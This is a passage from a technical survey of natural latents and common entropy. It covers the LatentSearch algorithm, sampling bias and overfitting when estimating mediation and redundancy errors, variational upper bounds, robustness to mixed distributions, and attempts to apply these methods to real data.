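The algorithm starts from random entries P[λ|x,y]. At each step it computes P[λ|x], P[λ|y] and P[λ] from the current entries and replaces the entries with

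P[λ|x,y] ∝ P[λ|x] P[λ|y] / P[λ]^(1−β),

normalized within each cell. Like the fixed-point condition for the natural-latent total error, this is a product of powers of the simpler distributions.

Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that the points where the algorithm stops changing are stationary points of the loss. Only for β = 1 do they prove that it converges, to a local minimum or a saddle point, unless it starts at a local maximum. In their experiments it converged for every β up to 1. The proven case is the least useful one, because at β = 1 the loss equals

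I(X;Y) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ|X,Y).

The last three terms together are never negative, so no latent beats the constant one.

The weight β plays the same role as Daniel C's entropy constraint. Lowering β from just below 1 toward 0 moves the best latent from one end of his range, near the largest redundant variable, to the other, near a smallest mediator.

To estimate the common entropy, the procedure runs LatentSearch once for each of many values of β, with a new random start each time. It discards every latent whose mediation error exceeds a threshold, usually 0.001 bits, and keeps the remaining latent with the lowest entropy. The synthetic tests used 50 values of β between 0 and 0.1, with 500 updates each. Since each β gets only one start, a bad result could come from either the value of β or the starting point.

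### How well the search worked

In their main synthetic test, Kocaoglu and colleagues generated 100 tables of each size from a hidden cause with at most one bit of entropy. They checked how often LatentSearch found a latent with less entropy than the true cause. Its performance declined slowly as the number of values per variable rose from 5 to 30. The tables were known exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the decline.

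The comparison with gradient descent matters most for natural latents. When X, Y and the latent each had five values, LatentSearch converged in about 200 updates, or 0.01 seconds. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 took 350,000 updates, or 27 seconds, and found worse latents. With larger steps, it did not converge. The test covered only fixed step sizes, so variants such as Adam might be faster. Still, the result suggests trying the corresponding fixed-point iteration for the natural-latent total error.

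Kocaoglu and colleagues also ran the search on the Tuebingen collection, which has around 100 real cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Here they had to estimate the tables from samples. For most pairs, the lowest entropy they found was at least 0.8 times the smaller of H(X) and H(Y), so they used 0.8 as the dividing line between a shared cause and a direct influence. Apart from the small tolerance on mediation, a search can only overestimate the common entropy of a given table, so some of these values may be high because the search missed a simpler latent.

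*Quantum Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Common Causes* (Javidian, Aggarwal and Jacob, 2021) provides an example of such a failure. The paper extends the algorithm by replacing the probability tables with density matrices, which describe quantum states, and adapting the update rule to them. It also includes a run of the original algorithm on altitude and temperature, each divided into five levels. The lowest mediation error found was 0.174 bits, even though a trivial latent, a copy of altitude, has a mediation error of zero.

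On the first 41 Tuebingen pairs, Javidian and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.83 for the quantum version, against 0.32 or 0.49 for the original, depending on its threshold. But all 41 pairs involve a direct influence, so a program that always answered "direct" would have scored 1. Because the quantum version tends to return lower entropies, they also used synthetic data to choose a dividing line of 0.2 for it instead of 0.8. They note that the quantum version isn't guaranteed to find a global optimum either.

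Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan question the goal of finding the smallest mediator. For two binary variables, this mediator always sets some probabilities to exactly zero, which they consider unrealistic without prior evidence. It can also be a poor predictor. In the two-bit example, learning that Λ has its more common value gives a 90 percent chance that X = 1, which is no better than learning that Y = 1. Among mediators with a fixed number of values, they prefer the one whose value is most uncertain once both observables are known. With two values, this criterion selects a hidden fair bit, and X and Y are independent noisy copies of it, each wrong 5.3 percent of the time.

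### Comparison on the two-bit example

Both objectives have a simple relation to the natural-latent total error. Substituting the identity for the redundancy errors into the stochastic total gives

T = 2 I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y).

At β = 1/2, doubling the LatentSearch loss and subtracting I(X;Y) gives T + H(Λ|X,Y), because the loss has H(Λ) where T has I(Λ;X,Y). The deterministic total is T + 2 H(Λ|X,Y), and the weighted sum of informations is T + 3 H(Λ|X,Y). The four objectives are equal whenever Λ is a function of X and Y, and differ only in how heavily they penalize randomness in Λ. The table gives their values in nats for a flip probability of 0.1.

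| Latent | Entropy | Sum of informations | Stochastic total | LatentSearch, β = 1/2 (rescaled) | Deterministic total | Weighted sum of informations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Copy of X | 0.693 | 1.061 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Smallest mediator | 0.687 | 1.025 | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.349 | 0.379 |
| Hidden fair bit | 0.693 | 0.973 | 0.237 | 0.325 | 0.413 | 0.501 |
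| Lowest stochastic total | 0.693 | 0.789 | 0.186 | 0.414 | 0.642 | 0.870 |

With the entropy fixed at 0.693, a copy of one variable maximizes Daniel C's objective. The sum of a latent's mutual informations with X and Y can't exceed H(Λ) + I(X;Y), which is 1.061 here, and a copy reaches that bound. The copy is also the best deterministic latent for the pair, but its stochastic total is well above the minimum.

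Among the latents in the table, the LatentSearch loss is lowest for the smallest mediator when β is below 0.54 and for the constant when β is higher. The copy and the hidden fair bit have the same loss at every β because both mediate perfectly and have the same entropy, although their redundancy errors add up to 0.325 and 0.237, respectively. No positive β makes the latent in the last row optimal, because the smallest mediator has lower entropy and lower mediation error. Finding that latent requires changing the penalty from H(Λ) to I(Λ;X,Y). With this change, the loss at β = 1/2 equals the stochastic total error, up to a constant and a factor of two.

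## Minimizing the errors when only samples are available

Most of the searches described so far started from a table P[X,Y] that the researchers knew exactly. With real data, they would have only N samples of (X,Y) and would have to estimate the errors from those.

### Bias in the estimated errors

The simplest method, plug-in estimation, counts how often each combination occurs and treats the frequencies as the true probabilities. Even if X and Y are exactly independent given Λ, the frequencies will show some accidental dependence, and because mutual information can't be negative, these accidents never cancel out. To calculate the size of the effect, write

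I(X;Y|Λ) = H(X,Λ) + H(Y,Λ) − H(X,Y,Λ) − H(Λ).

The plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low by about (K−1)/2N nats for a variable with K possible values. Applying this to all four terms gives a mediation error that is too high by about

(|X|−1)(|Y|−1)|Λ| / 2N,

where |X| is the number of values X can take.

| Values of X and of Y | Values of Λ | Bias with 1,000 samples (nats) | Samples needed for a bias of 0.001 nats |
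|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.006 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.16 | 162,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 405,000 |

A bias of 0.16 nats is large compared with the errors that count as small in the theory. In the earlier coin example by Wentworth and Lorell, the median's redundancy error is only 0.040 nats. By their theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines the median to within 0.08 nats, half the sampling bias. They could calculate such small numbers because they summed over the exact distribution. With C = 96 and ten-valued observables, the machine-checked theorem requires an even smaller error, a stochastic total below 0.012 nats.

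Subtracting the expected bias helps but leaves random variation. If X and Y are independent given Λ, the estimate in the ten-valued example has a standard deviation of about 0.013 nats, as large as the total error that the theorem requires.

The formula applies if Λ is a third measured variable, or if the researcher draws a random value of it for each sample. For a trained latent, the probabilities P[λ|x,y] are known, so multiplying the estimated table by them is better than drawing values. For a four-valued latent unrelated to the observables, multiplying instead of drawing reduces the bias in the mediation error from 0.16 to 0.04 nats.

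The redundancy errors then have the opposite bias. For fixed P[λ|x,y], each one is a concave function of the table, so its average over many datasets is at most its true value. For two ten-valued observables and 1,000 samples, the plug-in total is about 0.041 nats too high for the constant latent and 0.045 too low for a copy of X, so the copy can look better even when it is slightly worse.

These approximations fail when most cells of the table are empty. If X and Y are independent and each has 100 equally likely values, 1,000 samples give a plug-in mutual information of about 2.3 nats, although the true value is zero.

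### Overfitting the latent

Choosing Λ using the same sample adds a further error, because the optimizer selects latents that fit chance patterns in that sample. Suppose X and Y are independent random strings of 1000 bits. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, no string will occur twice, so each X appears with exactly one Y. A copy of X then has zero mediation error and zero redundancy errors in the sample, even in the deterministic version, so it looks like a perfect natural latent although its true redundancy error is 693 nats.

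An optimizer has fewer candidates to choose from on a small table, but it can still pick one whose estimated error is too low by chance. If all 21,147 functions on a three-by-three table had the same true error and their estimates were normally distributed, the lowest estimate could be too low by up to 4.5 standard deviations on average.

Minimizing the total error gives some protection against fitting sampling noise, because an uninformative latent remains a local minimum as long as the maximal correlation between the observables is below 1/2. For independent ten-valued observables, noise in 1,000 samples produces a maximal correlation of about 0.17, so a local search that starts near an uninformative latent tends to stay there. With around 100 samples, noise can raise the correlation to 1/2, and the search then begins to fit that noise.

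The usual remedy is to choose the latent with one part of the data and measure its errors on another, so that chance patterns in the held-out samples can't influence the choice. But splitting the data makes the plug-in bias worse, because each estimate uses fewer samples. If the researcher in the ten-valued example holds out half of the 1,000 samples, the formula's bias doubles to 0.32 nats. Avoiding both problems requires an estimate that doesn't recount frequencies in the held-out data.

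### Upper and lower bounds

For large observables, researchers usually replace the table with neural networks. Popular estimators of mutual information, such as MINE and InfoNCE, train a network to distinguish real pairs (x,y) from pairs made by shuffling. The better the network does, the more dependence there must be. MINE uses the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ E[f(X,Y)] − ln E′[exp f(X,Y)],

where f is the network's output and E′ is an average over shuffled pairs. This is a lower bound. It is useful for maximizing a dependence, since raising the bound guarantees that the dependence is at least that large. When minimizing a mediation error, however, the optimizer can lower the estimate by choosing a latent that leaves dependence the network fails to detect. InfoNCE also has a ceiling equal to the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares. With 1,000 pairs at a time, it can't report more than 6.9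 nats, even if the observables share 693.

Minimization needs an upper bound, which a result in the appendix of Wentworth and Lorell provides. They call it factorization transfer. If any distribution Q has a given factorization, then P's error for that factorization is at most D(P‖Q). So we can use trained models in place of the unknown true factors. For mediation, let r(λ), q(x|λ) and q(y|λ) be such models. Then

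I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ E[ ln P[λ|x,y] − ln r(λ) − ln q(x|λ) − ln q(y|λ) ] − H(X,Y).

The expectation is the loss of a variational autoencoder with a separate decoder for each observable. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a latent and reconstructs the data from it. H(X,Y) can be omitted during training because it doesn't depend on the latent.

For a latent with few values, it is easier not to model X and Y at all. Rearranging the stochastic total error gives

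T = I(X;Y) + 2H(Λ|X) + 2H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ) − 3H(Λ|X,Y).

Again, the first term is the same for every latent. H(Λ|X,Y) is the average entropy of the known probabilities P[λ|x,y], and H(Λ) is the entropy of a variable with only a few values, which needs few samples. The remaining two terms have upper bounds in the form of ordinary classification losses. If a classifier s(λ|x) predicts Λ from X, then

H(Λ|X) ≤ −E[ ln s(λ|x) ],

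and likewise for Y. A researcher can train the latent and the two classifiers together, then fix all three and average the losses over held-out samples. The average of a fixed classifier's loss has no plug-in bias. An imperfect classifier makes the latent look worse than it is, which is the safe direction.

For the constant latent, the total error is I(X;Y) and all the other terms are zero. So if the sum of those other terms is reliably negative for a trained latent on held-out data, the trained latent beats the constant one, even if I(X;Y) is unknown. In the two-bit example with a flip probability of 0.1, this sum is −0.182 for the best stochastic latent and −0.043 for a copy of X.

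The need for upper bounds is also a reason to consider the objective in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. That objective maximizes I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ) at a fixed entropy, so it needs lower bounds instead.

### Rare events missing from the sample

No choice of bound can reveal an event that never appears in the data. Take the earlier pair of random strings that usually match, but with a million bits and a mismatch probability of 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a 90 percent chance of containing no mismatch. Two latents then look equally perfect:

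- A copy of X has a true redundancy error of about 100 bits, because a mismatch leaves a million bits unexplained.
- The earlier latent, which reports either the shared string or "no match", has redundancy errors of only 0.0015 bits.

They agree on every pair in the sample, so held-out evaluation will usually fail to distinguish them too. The KL error is the product of a tiny probability and a huge surprise, and the surprise can't be estimated from the sample. The counterexamples to the 2025 resampling theorem are an extreme case, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. The Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the surprise, so rare events affect it much less.

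Empty cells cause a related problem for exact natural latents. A comment on the original mathematical post by Wentworth and Lorell calls zero probabilities "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. But if an event doesn't occur in 1,000 samples, its probability could be as high as 0.003 at the 95 percent confidence level.

In an example from the 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, Y is a perfect copy of a fair bit X, so that bit is an exact natural latent. If an independent coin flip replaces Y 1 percent of the time, no informative variable can be computed with certainty from X alone and also from Y alone, though the mutual information between X and Y falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. The replacement matches X half of the time, so X and Y differ in 0.5 percent of cases. A sample of 100 pairs therefore has a 61 percent chance of showing no difference, which would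 wrongly suggest that an exact natural latent exists.

### When two distributions are almost the same

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same P[X,Y], but if they train their models on different samples, sampling error will make their distributions slightly different. Hopefully, if the distributions are close, their natural latents will be similar too.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth published in 2024, shows that this can fail. Let X be a random string of a million bits sent through a channel, and let Y be the output. In the distribution P₀ the channel works and Y equals X. In Q₀ it is broken and Y is an independent random string. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰:

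P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀.

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction, because a typical outcome under one is 2⁵⁰ times less likely under the other. For Alice, a copy of X is a natural latent, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of about 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or 2⁻³⁰ bits. For Bob, the constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Both latents are nearly perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits about X and Bob's contains none. With longer strings and smaller mixing probabilities, this difference in information grows exponentially relative to the divergence.

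A divergence of 50 bits is small next to a million, but Alice and Bob still expect completely different things. The problem persists for much closer distributions. If Alice keeps P but Bob thinks that the channel works with probability 0.999, the divergences are about 0.0014 bits from P to Q and 0.039 bits from Q to P. A copy of X still has a redundancy error of 2⁻³⁰ bits under P, but about 1,000 bits under Q. There is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 samples from Q contain no sign of a broken channel.

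Wentworth considered three responses. The first was to use a different measure of closeness, but he wanted to keep KL divergence for its links to information theory and thermodynamics. The second was to require both agents to use the latents from his 2024 resampling construction. In the million-bit example, their latents still contain very different amounts of information, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. An addendum extends this to other distributions, with a bound that grows with the number of observables. By the chain rule, the disagreement for n observables is at most (n+1) D(P‖Q), which is 150 bits here. The third was to assume a single true distribution and ask whether each agent's latent is approximately natural under it. This is closest to training on samples, but it brings back the problem of estimating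 the errors.

Some commenters doubted that robustness was desirable. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about the brain, even though it provides few bits compared with the brain's complexity. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, rather than look for a single latent of the mixture. Both points fit the channel example, in which learning whether the channel works should change what can be inferred about Y from X. But they don't help a researcher whose sample lacks the evidence to tell the hypotheses apart.

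The problem was still open when Wentworth and Lorell published their 2025 paper. Wentworth said in a comment that the theorems are not robust when the agreement condition holds only approximately. He thought a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, partly avoided the problem. Someone questioned this in a reply, because both agents still observe the same data in that version.

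According to a later result, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a latent that stays approximately natural when the weights of a mixture change is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. A researcher with data from several sources could therefore check a latent by changing the proportions of the sources and measuring the errors again. In the million-bit example, giving the broken channel more weight would reveal the weakness of Alice's copy. The check only works for sources that the researcher knows about and can sample.

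### A test with three measured variables

The dataset test from *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* doesn't require training a latent, but it does require estimating three errors from samples. If A, B and C are measured variables and C is treated as the latent of A and B, the mediation error is I(A;B|C) and the redundancy errors are I(C;B|A) and I(C;A|B).

Suppose we flip the same coin in three long batches, A, B and C, and use C as the latent for A and B. Given C, the estimates of the coin's bias from A and B still have a correlation of 1/2, so the mediation error is −½ ln(3/4) = 0.144 nats. By symmetry, both redundancy errors are also 0.144 nats. The total is 0.43 nats, lower than the 0.69 nats for the exact bias. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* reports the same 0.144 nats, about a fifth of a bit, as the limit for the best balance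 of errors between nearly identical normally distributed observables, so a third measurement can be as good a latent as any when judged by its largest error.

These errors are hard to estimate from samples when the variables have many possible values. If each batch has 1,000 flips, the number of heads has 1,001 possible values, and a table of all three counts has about a billion cells. Grouping each count into ten ranges makes the table manageable, but with 1,000 samples the plug-in bias is still 0.41 nats for each error, nearly three times the error. Reducing the bias to 0.01 nats takes about 40,000 samples. For two-valued variables, the bias is only 1/N for each error, so 1,000 samples would be enough to estimate moderate errors.

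A researcher can also shuffle the values of A among samples that have the same value of C. This removes any dependence between A and B given C, so the average estimate after shuffling shows how much apparent dependence comes from chance. The aim is to measure the error and its uncertainty, since real variables are almost never exactly independent, so a test with a large enough sample would reject exact independence for nearly every triple.

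A triple is interesting only if its total error is well below the trivial bound for each pair, since three unrelated variables pass the test perfectly, and so do three copies of the same variable. Searching many triples also creates the selection problem again. A dataset with 1,000 variables has about 166 million triples, so promising ones need a second test on new data.

### Attempts with real data

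As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a latent on real data or network activations with these three errors as its loss. Wentworth and Lorell came closest with an image editor, described in the 2024 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of his research. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months trying to find natural latents inside an existing image-generating network. Natural latents should match human concepts better than other internal variables do, so Wentworth and Lorell hoped that users could edit them to change something recognizable in the picture.

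To save time, they tried the easiest method at every step. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they considered the project "a pretty major mistake". The update doesn't describe a loss function or report any mediation or redundancy errors, so the result is weak evidence about what minimizing those errors would do. Wentworth said in the comments that an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had been about as successful, but they had since raised their standards from moving anything in a natural way to edits like moving one person's head. They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics, without notable results.

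The 2025 update of *The Plan* says the main research focus has moved away from natural latents. It describes training several networks on images or video and looking for structure they all represent, but as a research direction rather than a completed experiment.

Researchers have applied related methods with other objectives to real data. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) train image-compression networks that separate information shared by two tasks from information specific to each. This approach consistently outperformed coding for each task independently across six vision benchmarks. A commenter on *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* pointed to another method, Correlation Explanation, which looks for latents that minimize the mediation error. LatentSearch has also been run on real cause-effect pairs.

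Normal distributions may make an experiment possible, because they replace the large probability table with a covariance matrix. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) uses canonical correlation analysis, which splits two normally distributed vectors into independent pairs of features, each with its own correlation. The post claims that the best approximate latent reduces the strong correlations to the same remaining level and ignores features whose correlations are already below it. Features should therefore disappear from the latent one at a time as the allowed error rises. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests testing this prediction on representations in neural networks, but reports only a random search over latents of a known normal distribution. A test on activations would also have to check how far they depart from normality, because the covariance matrix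 captures only linear dependence.
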